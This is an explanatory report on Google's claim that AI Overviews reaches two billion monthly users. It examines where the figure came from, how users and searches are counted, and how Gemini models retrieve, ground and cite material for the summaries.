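# Google's claim that AI Overviews reaches two billion monthly users

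## What did Google say in March 2026, and what is an AI Overview?

In March 2026 Dan Taylor, Google's vice president for global ads, told journalists at a virtual briefing that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users in over 200 countries and territories. He also said that Google handles about five trillion searches a year. His subject was advertising, specifically how AI is changing the way people look for products and what businesses stand to gain. An AI Overview is a summary that one of Google's Gemini models writes in answer to a search. Google shows it on the search results page, with links to the web pages it cites. A company's "monthly users" are the users it counts at least once in a month, by a method it may not publish.

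### The briefing

Taylor's figures come from press reports, and no transcript of the briefing appears to be public. The earliest dated account is the Daily Tribune's *Google supercharges search and ads*, which appeared in the Philippines on 13 March. Akintaro (2026) covered the briefing four days later in *Google says AI Overviews has hit 2 billion users globally*, written for Nairametrics, a Nigerian business site. Tech Digest, also Nigerian, reported the same user count.

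The accounts differ slightly. The Daily Tribune has "about five trillion" searches a year and "more than 40" languages, while Akintaro has "more than 5 trillion" searches and quotes Taylor as saying "40 languages". Akintaro's wording on searches is closer to Google's own. *The Rise of the Super-Empowered Consumer* (2026), a guide for marketers that Google published a month before the briefing, says "over 5 trillion" and dates the figure to January 2025 in its footnotes. Taylor also said "more than 5 trillion" in an interview that the podcast Mobile Dev Memo released on 14 April. The transcript, which the podcast's host, Seufert, published in *Google navigates the AI advertising era (with Dan Taylor)*, is the fullest record of how Taylor explains these products in his own words.

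The date of the briefing is less certain than its content. *Google says Gemini AI cuts irrelevant ads by 40 percent*, an article on an Indian trade site, covers a roundtable that Taylor held "on Thursday", probably 12 March, the day before the Daily Tribune's article. This may have been the same session or a separate one for Indian journalists. The Indian article has survey figures on Indian shoppers and no count of AI Overviews users, whereas Akintaro's has figures on Nigerian attitudes to AI, so Google seems to have supplied each country's press with local material. Such events are routine for Taylor. Mumbrella's *Google says AI Overviews drive shopping, some marketers aren’t sold* covers an earlier roundtable, held in October 2025, and includes Australian marketers who contradicted his account.

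Taylor's job is relevant to interpreting his remarks. According to Google's biography, *Dan Taylor*, he leads the commercialisation of its advertising products, and he told Seufert that he has spent about 20 years at Google, always on the business side. At the briefing he described an "expansionary moment" for Search. He meant that AI encourages people to ask Google longer and more varied questions, so the number of searches rises, including commercial ones, and advertisers get more chances to reach customers.

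Little of this wording was new. Srinivasan (2026), the head of Google's advertising business, had used "expansionary moment" in February in *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*. Taylor's description of AI Overviews as "one of the most successful launches in Search in the past decade" appears word for word in a post that Google (2025) wrote for advertisers the previous May. His sentence about two billion users closely follows one that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025, as reported in Digiday's *Google’s AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*. This repetition makes the press reports easier to trust as a record of what Google claims, since a transcript would be unlikely to contain a different number. It does not confirm the number itself, which rests on Google's internal counts.

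Taylor also said at the briefing that Google Lens, which lets people search by camera or image, handles more than 25 billion searches a month, and that one in five of them shows commercial intent. Twenty-five billion a month is 300 billion a year, or 6 percent of five trillion. He said that queries in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, are typically three times as long as standard ones, and that Gemini had reduced irrelevant advertisements by about 40 percent. He also said that people who click through from an AI Overview to a website tend to spend more time there. *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) had made a similar argument the summer before. Only the claim about time spent on websites concerns how people use AI Overviews. Lens and AI Mode are different products, and their growth is not evidence of what the two billion users do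 with an AI Overview.

### What a user sees

Taylor gave Seufert an example from his own household, a search on how to bring a cat on a flight. Google responds to any search with a page of links, advertisements and sometimes an AI Overview, a summary that usually appears at or near the top. In the cat example, the summary covers airline policies, vaccinations, ways to keep the animal calm and the need for a carrier that meets the rules. It includes links to cited pages, where a traveller can check an airline's exact policy.

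The organic results appear below the summary. Google ranks these links by its own estimate of how useful they are for the search, and site owners cannot pay for a place among them. Paid advertisements can appear above, below or within an AI Overview, according to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*. In Taylor's example, a shop that sells pet carriers might take one of those positions. He told Seufert that the vast majority of searches never involve an advertisement.

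Google put direct answers on its results pages long before it had Gemini. A knowledge panel is a box of facts about a person, place or thing, and a featured snippet is a passage that Google lifts from a single web page. For an AI Overview, the model writes new text and can draw on several pages. According to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), Google built the feature after concluding that no single page answers some questions well. In the cat search, for example, an airline's site has its rules and a vet's site has advice on keeping a cat calm, so before 2023 the traveller would have had to open both.

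When AI Overviews launched, 9to5Google (2024) observed that the feature pushed the traditional links down the page, sometimes out of view. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, presents the summary as a starting point, a "snapshot with key information and links to dig deeper". Readers can follow those links, but anyone who wanted the traditional list of websites has to scroll for it.

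Users could not turn off AI Overviews. In help pages from 2024, Google called them a core Search feature, like knowledge panels, and offered a Web filter as the alternative. Selecting the filter after a search brings up a page of text links with no AI Overview. When asked why there was no off switch, Google said it had tested the feature extensively to learn where generative AI helps most, according to the company's answers in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews*. That answer explains why Google thought the summaries were useful, but hardly why someone who disagrees should have to select a filter after searching.

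What the user does next matters most to publishers, meaning any person or organisation that runs a website whose pages Google can show or summarise. The click-through rate measures this as the share of visits to a results page that end in a click on a given kind of link. In a zero-click search, the user clicks no link on the results page.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people make the cat search and each clicks at most one link. Sixty choose an organic result, 20 choose an advertisement and 10 choose a link inside the AI Overview. The click-through rate is then 6 percent for organic results, 2 percent for advertisements and 1 percent for the cited links, and the other 910 searches are zero-click. One measure can change without the other. If 20 of the 60 people had chosen an advertisement instead, the organic rate would have dropped to 4 percent, but the number of zero-click searches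 would still have been 910.

A zero-click search can also mean different things. One traveller reads the vaccination rules in the summary and is satisfied. Another finds the summary too vague and types a new question without clicking anything. Both searches count as zero-click, though Google served only the first traveller well. The publisher whose page was summarised gets no visit in either case.

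### From experiment to default

Google announced the forerunner of AI Overviews, Search Generative Experience, in May 2023. *Supercharging Search with generative AI* presented it as an experiment, available only in the United States and in English, on the desktop version of Chrome and in the Google app. People had to opt in through a waiting list for Search Labs, Google's programme for early experiments. On 25 May, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023) announced that access was beginning to open. In March 2024, according to Search Engine Land, Google started testing the summaries on some users who had not opted in. On 14 May 2024, Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president for Search, announced in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) that the feature was expanding under its present name. It would begin rolling out to everyone in the United States,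 she wrote in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Is Expanding A.I. Feature Availability in Search*. She expected hundreds of millions of people to have access within the week and more than a billion by the end of the year.

A forecast that large was possible only because Google had made the feature a default. In 2023, people had to sign up to try the experiment. From May 2024, Americans who typed an ordinary question into Google might get an AI Overview without asking for one or even knowing the feature existed.

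### AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app

Google also offers its models to the public in two other forms, which people reporting on the company's user numbers can easily confuse with AI Overviews.

AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search. In its advice to marketers, Google says a user asks a question, gets a written response with web links, and can then ask follow-up questions. The company rolled it out in the United States in 2025. Digiday's *How Google is adapting its traditional search ads for AI Mode* compares it to a chatbot more than to a page of links. Speaking to Seufert, Taylor placed AI Mode "between a chatbot and a traditional search engine" and called AI Overviews an extension of traditional search. The traveller with the cat could ask AI Mode which airlines allow pets in the cabin, then ask which of those fly to Lisbon, without restating the whole problem.

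The Gemini app is a chatbot that Google runs separately from Search. People are likely to confuse it with AI Overviews because the models that write AI Overviews are also called Gemini, but a person has to open the app to use it, and it shows a conversation instead of a results page. The app had 750 million monthly users at the time of Taylor's briefing, according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. It passed one billion by late October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

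Google counts users of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app separately. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users and the Gemini app had 950 million. Two months earlier, Google (2026) said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion. Adding these figures would not give the total number of people using the products, because someone who uses all three in a month is counted three times.

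AI Overviews and AI Mode were easier to tell apart in March 2026 than they are now. In May, as the marketing agency Monks noted, Google announced that people could ask follow-up questions directly from an AI Overview, and by July Pichai was describing the two as "one seamless Search experience". Someone who reads the summary about cats on flights and types a second question beneath it may end up in AI Mode, and could plausibly count as a monthly user of both products.

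## Were the figures new, and what do they count?

Neither figure was new. Sundar Pichai gave the user count to investors on 23 July 2025, almost eight months before Taylor's briefing. According to the transcript, *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025) from Google's parent company, Alphabet, he said AI Overviews had "over 2 billion monthly users across more than 200 countries and territories", in 40 languages. Taylor repeated the numbers of users and countries and, according to one press account, the number of languages.

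The search count was even older. Srinivasan (2025) told advertisers in *AI, personalization and the future of shopping*, a post of 3 March 2025, that Google saw "more than 5 trillion searches" a year. She cites Google's internal data from January 2025 in a footnote, so the figure was 14 months old when Taylor used it.

Some press coverage presented the figure as new. Nairametrics, for example, wrote in its headline that AI Overviews "has hit" two billion users. The real number was probably higher by the March 2026 briefing. Google reported over 2 billion in July 2025 and over 2.5 billion in May 2026, and steady growth between those dates would put the number near 2.4 billion in March.

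### How the user count grew

Google's first claim of a billion monthly users for AI Overviews was a forecast. On 28 October 2024, as Google began extending the feature to more than 100 countries, Venkatachary (2024) wrote in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* that it "will have more than 1 billion global users every month". Pichai (2024) told investors that week that it "will now reach" that many. Google could not yet have counted these users because the rollout had only just started. It presumably based the forecast on the number of people who already used Search in those countries.

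Pichai presented the later figures as counts. Pichai (2025) reported over 1.5 billion users a month on the April earnings call, three months before he announced two billion. Storyboard18's *AI overviews and AI mode are dramatically improving Search* (2025) still gave the figure as "over two billion" at the end of October. Pichai (2026) announced the next increase, to over 2.5 billion, on 19 May 2026 in *I/O 2026*, his speech to Google's annual developer conference. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* repeated that number on 3 June.

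| Date | Monthly users of AI Overviews | Source and occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2024 | More than 1 billion (forecast) | Venkatachary, blog post on the new countries |
| April 2025 | Over 1.5 billion | Pichai, earnings call |
| 23 July 2025 | Over 2 billion | Alphabet, earnings call |
| October 2025 | Over 2 billion | Storyboard18, report on Pichai's remarks |
| March 2026 | More than 2 billion | Taylor, press briefing |
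| 19 May 2026 | Over 2.5 billion | Pichai, developer conference |
| 3 June 2026 | Over 2.5 billion | Google, blog post for website owners |

The May 2026 figure appears to be the latest. In July, Pichai gave investors user totals for AI Mode and the Gemini app but none for AI Overviews. On 19 October, EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) still used the number from June.

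Google announced each new total in the table on an earnings call or at its developer conference, except the first, which it published in a blog post in the same week as an earnings call. A briefing for journalists about advertising was therefore an unlikely place for a new total, which may be why Taylor had nothing newer to offer.

Each figure is a minimum, so the figures are good evidence that the audience grew but not of how fast it grew in any one quarter. Taken at face value, they show growth speeding up and then slowing sharply, with the count rising by half a billion in the three months from April to July 2025 and by another half-billion over the next ten months. But if AI Overviews had 1.9 billion users in April 2025 and 2.05 billion in July, both of Pichai's statements would have been true and the increase would have been only 150 million.

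### Why the count rises

Because AI Overviews is on by default, every country that Google adds brings in users who did not ask for it. TechRepublic reported that after the American launch in May 2024, the feature reached the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil by August. It was on by default in all seven countries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Rolling Out To 100+ Countries & Billion+ Users* (2024). Some people saw the summaries before the feature launched in their country. Google disclosed in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to Canada* (2024) that it had been testing them on a small percentage of Canadian search traffic.

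In April 2025 Pichai said Google was rolling out AI Overviews "in new countries, to more users, and to more queries". Google controls all three. Expanding to new countries adds users, and so does showing summaries on more queries, even if nobody searches more than before.

Google could gain monthly users just by showing AI Overviews on more searches. Suppose a person makes ten searches a month, each with the same independent chance, *p*, of bringing up an AI Overview. The chance that this person sees at least one, and so could count as a monthly user, is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That is about 40 percent if the summaries appear on 5 percent of searches, and about 80 percent if they appear on 15 percent. Among a million such people, going from 5 to 15 percent would add about 400,000 monthly users.

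Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* cites a study that put the average American at 126 Google searches a month. Someone who searches that often would almost certainly see a summary in any given month even if only 5 percent of searches produced one, so showing summaries on more searches would add almost no heavy users to the count. Growth therefore has to come mainly from places Google has newly added and from people who search only occasionally.

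The largest change in availability during the period came between two of the counts. On 20 May 2025, Budaraju (2025) announced in *AI Overviews are now available in over 200 countries and territories* that the feature was launching in new countries and in languages including Arabic, Chinese, Malay and Urdu. Arabic and Urdu together have hundreds of millions of speakers. Pichai had reported 1.5 billion users four weeks earlier and reported two billion nine weeks later. The expansion probably accounts for a good part of that increase, but Google has published no breakdown, and some of the growth may have come from countries that already had the summaries.

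Google explains the growth differently, arguing that people who see AI Overviews like them and come back with more questions. Budaraju wrote that in the United States and India the feature was increasing use of Google by over 10 percent for the kinds of query that show summaries, and in July Pichai extended the claim to the whole world. This could well be true, but it concerns the number of searches, not the number of users. Someone who goes from 50 searches a month to 55 because the summaries are useful still counts as one monthly user. The claim also comes from Google's own data, and neither statement explains how the company worked out what people would have searched for without the feature.

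The journalists Oreskovic and Goldman (2026), in *Google’s I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt*, also took the 2.5 billion as a sign of how Google can use its existing products to spread new AI features. At the time, 13 Google products had more than a billion users each, and five of them had more than three billion. Search is very probably one of those five, in which case AI Overviews could still grow without Google gaining any new users.

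### How users can avoid the summaries

Google offers a Web filter instead of an off switch, but users can select it only after a search, when the ordinary results page may already have shown them an AI Overview.

Browser extensions go further. One called Bye Bye, Google AI hides AI Overviews and some of Google's other AI features. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* says its writer had kept the extension installed in Chrome since a colleague wrote about it the year before. The writer accepted, going by Google's numbers, that it was unusual to dislike the summaries this much.

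The monthly count can't really show how many people want AI Overviews. To stay out of it, a person has to avoid every AI Overview for about 30 days. Forgetting to use the filter once, or borrowing a phone without the extension that hides the summaries, could be enough to be counted. Even the extension may not affect the count, because hiding a summary in the browser does not necessarily stop Google from sending it. If Google counts the summaries it sends, its two billion users include some who installed software specifically to avoid them. Using another search engine is the surest way to stay out of the count.

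### What makes someone a monthly user

Google has announced the total without explaining how it counts users. Its wording has also changed. Venkatachary wrote of "global users every month", Pichai said "monthly users" in 2025, and by May 2026 he was saying "monthly active users". The last is a standard term in the technology industry, but each company decides what counts as active. Sending a message is an obvious test for a chatbot, but an AI Overview requires no action from the person looking at it.

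Google might count a user when it sends a results page with a summary, when the summary appears on the screen, or when the user expands a summary that the page shows only in part. The first rule would include people who scrolled straight past the summary, and the last would leave out people who got their answer from its opening sentence. The number of users could differ a great deal between these rules, and Google doesn't specify in any of the announcements which one it applies.

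The total could also be too high or too low as a count of people. If someone searches on a phone while signed in to a Google account and on an office computer while signed out, Google may count them twice. Google may instead count too few people if a family shares a tablet. Double counting seems the more likely problem in countries where many people own more than one device.

It is also unclear where a person has to see the summary to be counted. At the July 2025 earnings call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, described people bringing up an AI Overview in the middle of a mobile game with Circle to Search, which lets them search for something on an Android phone's screen without leaving the app. Google's June 2026 post for website owners also lists "AI Overviews in Discover". Discover is the feed of recommended articles that Google shows to people who have not searched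 for anything. Google did not say whether the 2.5 billion includes readers of that feed.

The lack of a daily figure matters most for judging how much people use the feature. If two billion people each saw one AI Overview a month, they would see two billion summaries in total, but if they each saw one a day, the total would be about 60 billion. At five trillion searches a year, or about 417 billion a month, summaries would appear on roughly 0.5 percent of searches in the first case and about 14 percent in the second. Both are consistent with everything Taylor said at the briefing. Estimating the real number of summaries per user requires outside measurements of how often they appear.

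Google has released more detailed figures for AI Mode. It reported more than 75 million daily users in October 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. A few months earlier, it had said that the first 100 million monthly users were in the United States and India. For AI Overviews, the announcements above give only a worldwide total, with no daily figure or count for any country.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, defines search engine users independently of Google. It requires search engines to publish their average number of monthly "active recipients" in the EU at least every six months. These are people who submit a query and see indexed information in response. The count covers the whole search engine, so it includes people who see no AI Overview all month. The figure could at best set an upper limit on the number of people in the EU who use AI Overviews.

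### AI Mode, the Gemini app and ChatGPT

AI Overviews has a larger reported audience than the AI products people usually compare it with. But those products have grown quickly, and they reached some milestones earlier than Google's quarterly reports might suggest.

Mohan (2026) announced in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users by 19 May 2026, two months before the July earnings call. She added that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. By Pichai's figures, the Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 900 million a year later. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* that the app reached one billion in August 2026, and EconoTimes gives the date as 11 August.

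ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, by the company's own count. Google's figures are monthly, so comparing the published numbers directly makes ChatGPT look smaller than it is, with less than half the audience of AI Overviews and only slightly more than that of the Gemini app. ChatGPT's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion, and it is almost certainly larger, because some people open a chatbot only every few weeks.

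A more basic difference is that people who use ChatGPT have decided to ask an AI system something. Someone who searches Google for an airline's rules on cats has made no such decision, and Google counts them whether or not they welcome the overview. The size of the audience is therefore a weak measure of demand. It is a good measure of exposure, though, and AI Overviews could affect more people than a chatbot does because it reaches those who would never look for an AI system.

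Gemini app users may not all have chosen it deliberately either. In 2025 Google was replacing Google Assistant, the voice assistant built into many phones, with Gemini. Pichai described this as an upgrade, with tablets, cars and headphones to follow. Someone who has always asked a phone to set a timer may have become a Gemini user without deciding to try a chatbot, depending on how Google counts such requests.

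Surveys and outside tracking avoid some of these problems because they apply one method to several products. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. EconoTimes reports that 44 percent had used ChatGPT and 24 percent had used Gemini. About half of all adults had used some AI chatbot, and 24 percent used one every day. The survey covers only one country and relies on memory, but it measures use that people are aware of.

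Comscore, which measures online audiences, instead tracked the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants. It found that ChatGPT's share fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error. Both sources put ChatGPT ahead of Gemini in the United States, though the gap narrowed in Comscore's figures. Neither source gives a number for AI Overviews comparable to Google's.

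### Where the five trillion comes from

Google has rarely said how many searches it handles. Search Engine Land compiled a history from the company's statements and from *The Search*, a book by the journalist John Battelle. Most of its early annual totals were converted from daily or monthly figures.

| Year | Searches a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1 billion | 3 million a day, as reported by Battelle |
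| 2004 | 73 billion | 200 million a day |
| 2009 | More than 365 billion | More than 1 billion a day |
| 2012 | 1.2 trillion | 100 billion a month |
| 2016 | At least 2 trillion | Google's statement that it handled "trillions" |
| 2025 | More than 5 trillion | Google's internal data |

In 2016, Google said only that it handled "trillions" of searches a year, and it confirmed to Search Engine Land that this could safely mean two trillion or more. People kept quoting the two trillion figure until March 2025. The apparent rise to five trillion therefore covers almost nine years without an update from Google, and it starts from a number that may have been too low. AI Overviews had been available for less than a year by January 2025, and only in a few countries for most of that time, so it can't explain much of the rise.

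The 2012 figure is a better starting point because Google gave an actual monthly number. Growth from 1.2 trillion to five trillion by the start of 2025 is about 12 percent a year.

Five trillion searches a year is about 417 billion a month, 13.7 billion a day or 158,500 a second. These averages are minimums, since Google said "more than". They cover every search on Google, including the many that show no AI Overview.

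An outside estimate supports the general size of Google's figure of more than five trillion searches a year. Hours after Search Engine Land reported Google's announcement, Rand Fishkin, who researches online marketing, published an estimate of 5.9 trillion. He based it on data from Datos, which records the online activity of a panel of users. Fishkin thought his estimate was a little high because the panel leans towards wealthier countries, where people probably search more. It is 18 percent above five trillion, which is consistent with Google's figure and close for two such different methods. The sources that report the number of AI Overviews users include no comparable check of it.

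It is less clear what Google counts as a search. Srinivasan did not say, for example, whether the total includes pictures that people submit through Google Lens. The definition has become more important since she wrote. In May 2026 Pichai said that Search "feels more like an ongoing conversation". If Google counts every follow-up question as a search, a person who asks AI Mode five short questions about flying with a cat, where they once typed a single query, adds four more searches to the total for the same trip.

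The five trillion figure is also out of date. Mohan wrote in May 2026 that queries were at an all-time high, and two months later Pichai said Search usage had set a record during the football World Cup. In October he told investors that queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which does not give the rate. If the number of searches had grown by 10 percent a year from January 2025, it would have been about 5.6 trillion when Taylor spoke and around six trillion by December 2026.

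## How does Google produce an AI Overview?

Most of what the public knows about how Google makes these summaries comes from Google. Its main account is a March 2025 paper, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, which the company later retitled *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search*. Google also publishes guidance for website owners on its Search Central site. Outsiders can see the question and the finished summary but have to infer much of what happens in between.

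When a traveller types "what do I need to fly to Lisbon with a cat", Google's systems first decide whether to show a summary. According to the paper, they show one when it would add something to the ordinary results and they have high confidence in its quality. They then search for material, and a Gemini model writes the summary.

### Query fan-out

Google may run several searches to answer the traveller's question. In query fan-out, the model generates related queries, Google runs them at the same time, and the model combines the results. In a Search Central guide introduced in May, Google (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the traveller's question about the cat, they might cover the airline's cabin rules, Portugal's vaccination requirements and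 ways to keep the animal calm.

The March 2025 paper describes fan-out only for AI Mode. In an earlier version of its guidance, *AI features and your website*, Google said only that AI Mode and AI Overviews "may use" the technique. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, has since explained on a podcast how it works in both products, according to Search Engine Journal. Google does not publish the extra queries or how many it runs, but Robby Stein, its vice president of product for Search, suggested in October 2025 that there could be dozens.

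Because of fan-out, an AI Overview that is working normally can cite a page that is missing from the results below it. For example, a vet's article on calming cats might rank 60th for the traveller's question but second for "keep cat calm on plane". If Google runs that second query in the background, the article becomes available to the model. The organic results still follow the ranking for the question the traveller typed, so the article doesn't appear near the top.

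Google presents the wider choice of pages as an advantage. In *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Stein (2026) announced a new model for Search in November and said its reasoning would improve fan-out. It would connect people to "a broader range of helpful links than before", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026). Neither text gives a figure for how much broader the range would be.

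Google's guide warns site owners that publishing a separate page for every query that fan-out could generate breaks Google's spam policy if they do it mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

### Where the material comes from

For each query, Google's ranking systems retrieve pages from its index, the stored record of web pages. The 2025 paper also lists the Knowledge Graph, the database of facts behind Google's knowledge panels, among the systems that work with the model. Responses can also include product listings and details of local businesses. A shop that sells pet carriers can send Google its product data directly.

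Google's guide describes its AI features as "rooted in" the core ranking systems. That phrase does not specify whether every background query gets the same full ranking as an ordinary search, and some search specialists think it does not. Search Engine Journal interpreted Todorovic's explanation as evidence of a separate retrieval layer on top of the traditional ranking.

Resoneo (2026), a search marketing agency, captured the data that Google's pages exchange with its servers and concluded that AI Mode shares its retrieval system with Web Guide, an optional experiment that groups links by theme. Pete Meyers of the marketing software company Moz reports that Web Guide runs on FastSearch, a lightweight retrieval system that came up in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Together these findings suggest that AI Mode also uses FastSearch, but both are inferences by outsiders and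 neither is about AI Overviews. If AI Overviews did use a lighter system, that system might rank the same pages in a different order, which would be another reason for its citations to differ from the organic results.

### Grounding

When a language model answers a question using only what it learned in training, its information stops at the date of its training data, and it can't reliably show where a statement came from. Grounding, which Google's guide also calls retrieval-augmented generation, means basing the answer on retrieved pages instead. If an airline changed its maximum carrier size last week, an ungrounded model would probably give the old size, while a grounded one could use the new size from the airline's page.

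*Google's AI Mode model knows little on its own* reports a small November 2026 test by DEJAN, an Australian agency that sells AI search services. With search turned off, DEJAN asked Gemini 4 Hydrogen ten times to list the agency's top ten products and services. The lists contained no real products, only generic entries such as "SEO consulting". With search turned on, the same model ran three queries and described the agency's software and tools correctly.

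The test covers one little-known company, and the agency ran it on the model directly, not on AI Overviews. A model will have learned far more in training about a large airline, so a sentence in a summary about one could come from training or from the retrieved pages, and the reader cannot easily tell which.

Google argues in its paper that AI Overviews generally avoids the "hallucinations" of other AI products, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence, because it shows only information that high-quality web results support. But Google also acknowledges in the paper that AI Overviews can misinterpret a web page or miss its context, and it writes on its help page that "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes."

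### How a grounded answer can still be wrong

An imaginary airline, Skylark, accepts kittens from 12 weeks old on domestic flights and from 16 weeks on international ones. A traveller in London asks whether a 14-week-old kitten can fly to Lisbon, and the correct answer is no.

Google might retrieve a poor source, such as an old forum post claiming that Skylark takes kittens from ten weeks on any route. The model then repeats this accurately, with a link, and the overview states that the kitten can fly. Or Google might retrieve the airline's own page, but the model might apply the 12-week domestic rule to an international flight. The model might also get the age limit right but add a €60 kitten fee that appears on none of the retrieved pages.

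A traveller who clicked the links could catch the misread rule and the unsupported fee, because the airline's page supports neither. The ten-week figure would pass the same check, because it does appear in the forum post. Following a link tests only whether the summary matches its source. The source may be wrong, so Google tells users on its help page to check important information in more than one place.

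Fan-out can make a weak source harder to notice. Owen (2026) points out in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* that the results of one poor background search can appear beside those of two good ones in the same confident text, with nothing to mark the difference.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Google warns in its paper that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?". This is probably because each version brings up pages that share its premise. Either answer could match its sources and still give the reader a one-sided view of iguanas.

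According to the paper, Google uses a countermeasure when training the AI Mode model, rewarding it for statements that are supported by the material it is given and likely to be accurate. The paper does not mention this training for the AI Overviews model.

### Which model writes the summaries

At least two models probably produce AI Overviews. Google added Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model built for speed, to Search on 12 November 2026. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that the model is the default for everyone in AI Mode but answers only the hardest questions in AI Overviews.

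For the rest, the last default that Google announced appears to be Gemini 3, which it adopted worldwide in January 2026, according to Google's *Just ask anything*. Google may have replaced it since without announcing it. Google also introduced Gemini 3 gradually. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reports that from November 2025 a router, a program that directs each question to a suitable model, sent only the most difficult questions to Gemini 3. If Google follows the same pattern, Hydrogen will eventually write the ordinary summaries too.

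The 2025 paper says that Google customises the Gemini model behind AI Overviews, but gives little detail about how. A test of the public version may therefore not show exactly how the model behaves in Search.

AI Mode tends to get new models first. Its default model moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. On 3 December, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that paying subscribers could use an even newer model there. So an impressive answer in AI Mode is weak evidence that an AI Overview on the same subject will be good.

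### How links are attached, and which pages qualify

Google says the links in an AI Overview lead to pages that support the information in it, but the model may not have taken a given sentence from the page linked beside it. In earlier guidance, Google said its models find more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", so some pages may mainly back up text that the model was already writing.

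In November 2026 Google published a separate document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which covers how it chooses the linked pages, how it checks that responses and links are accurate, and what site owners can do if Google misattributes their content. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported it as part of a wider update to Google's documentation on ranking.

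Google has also changed where the links appear. In May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced several changes to the links. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reports that one change was to put more links next to the text they support. The traveller can check the sentence on vaccinations more easily when a link directly follows it than when the link is in a list that covers the whole summary.

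To be cited, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short text preview under a link. The site's setting for generative AI features in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, must also allow it.

According to Google's guide, a site does not need special markup or an llms.txt file, which some owners add as a guide to their site for AI systems. Owners also do not have to break their articles into small pieces or rewrite them for a machine. Consultants sell some of these techniques as "generative engine optimisation", so Google's advice can help a small publisher decide what to pay for. Meeting the requirements makes a page eligible, but Google may still never cite it.

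### How AI Overviews and AI Mode became one experience

Google began joining AI Overviews and AI Mode in January 2026, when *Just ask anything* announced the follow-up questions that Google promoted again in May. 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) reports that the "Show more" button, which people tap to read the rest of an AI Overview, now opened AI Mode's chat interface. Google had been testing this since December and said that people preferred it.

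Google cautions in its 2025 paper that AI Mode may lose the context of earlier questions after several follow-ups, or carry that context into a question the user meant to be separate.

The AI Overview and the follow-up conversation are joined mainly in what the user sees. Gemini 3 may write the summary while a different model, Hydrogen, answers the follow-up. *AI features and your website* tells site owners that the two products can use different models and techniques, and so show different links. A publisher cited in the AI Overview could therefore go uncited in the conversation that follows.

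### What the answers cost

An AI answer takes more computing than a list of links because Google must run a language model and often several extra searches. According to gentic.news, a minor outlet, Stein said in an interview at the May conference that AI search costs more per query than traditional search.

In July 2026 Pichai told investors that Google had reduced the cost of AI Mode responses that quarter to the lowest level since launch, while adding more advanced features. He credited improvements in engineering and hardware. He did not say how much the cost fell or whether it also fell for AI Overviews.

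Google's total spending can rise even as the cost of each response falls, given how fast AI Mode has grown. If queries double in a quarter while the cost per response falls by 40 percent, total spending rises by 20 percent.

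## Where, and for which searches, do AI Overviews appear?

Google shows an AI Overview only for searches where it expects a summary to add something to the ordinary results and is confident of the summary's quality. In its March 2025 paper, Google gives the example of a person who wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources.

The paper also lists cases where Google is more cautious. Google aims to keep summaries off searches about "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics". It may leave them out for current events and breaking stories, where a page from an hour ago can already be wrong. It also tries to limit them in "data voids", uncommon or nonsensical searches that few good web pages answer. For questions about health or money, Google says it requires stronger support from reliable sources, but it does not promise to leave the summary out.

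According to TechWyse's *Google Confirms AI Overviews Are Reduced When User Engagement Is Low*, Robby Stein said that Google also stops showing AI Overviews for types of search where people do not engage with them. He gave the example of searches for a well-known person's name, where people often want photos, profiles or an official page.

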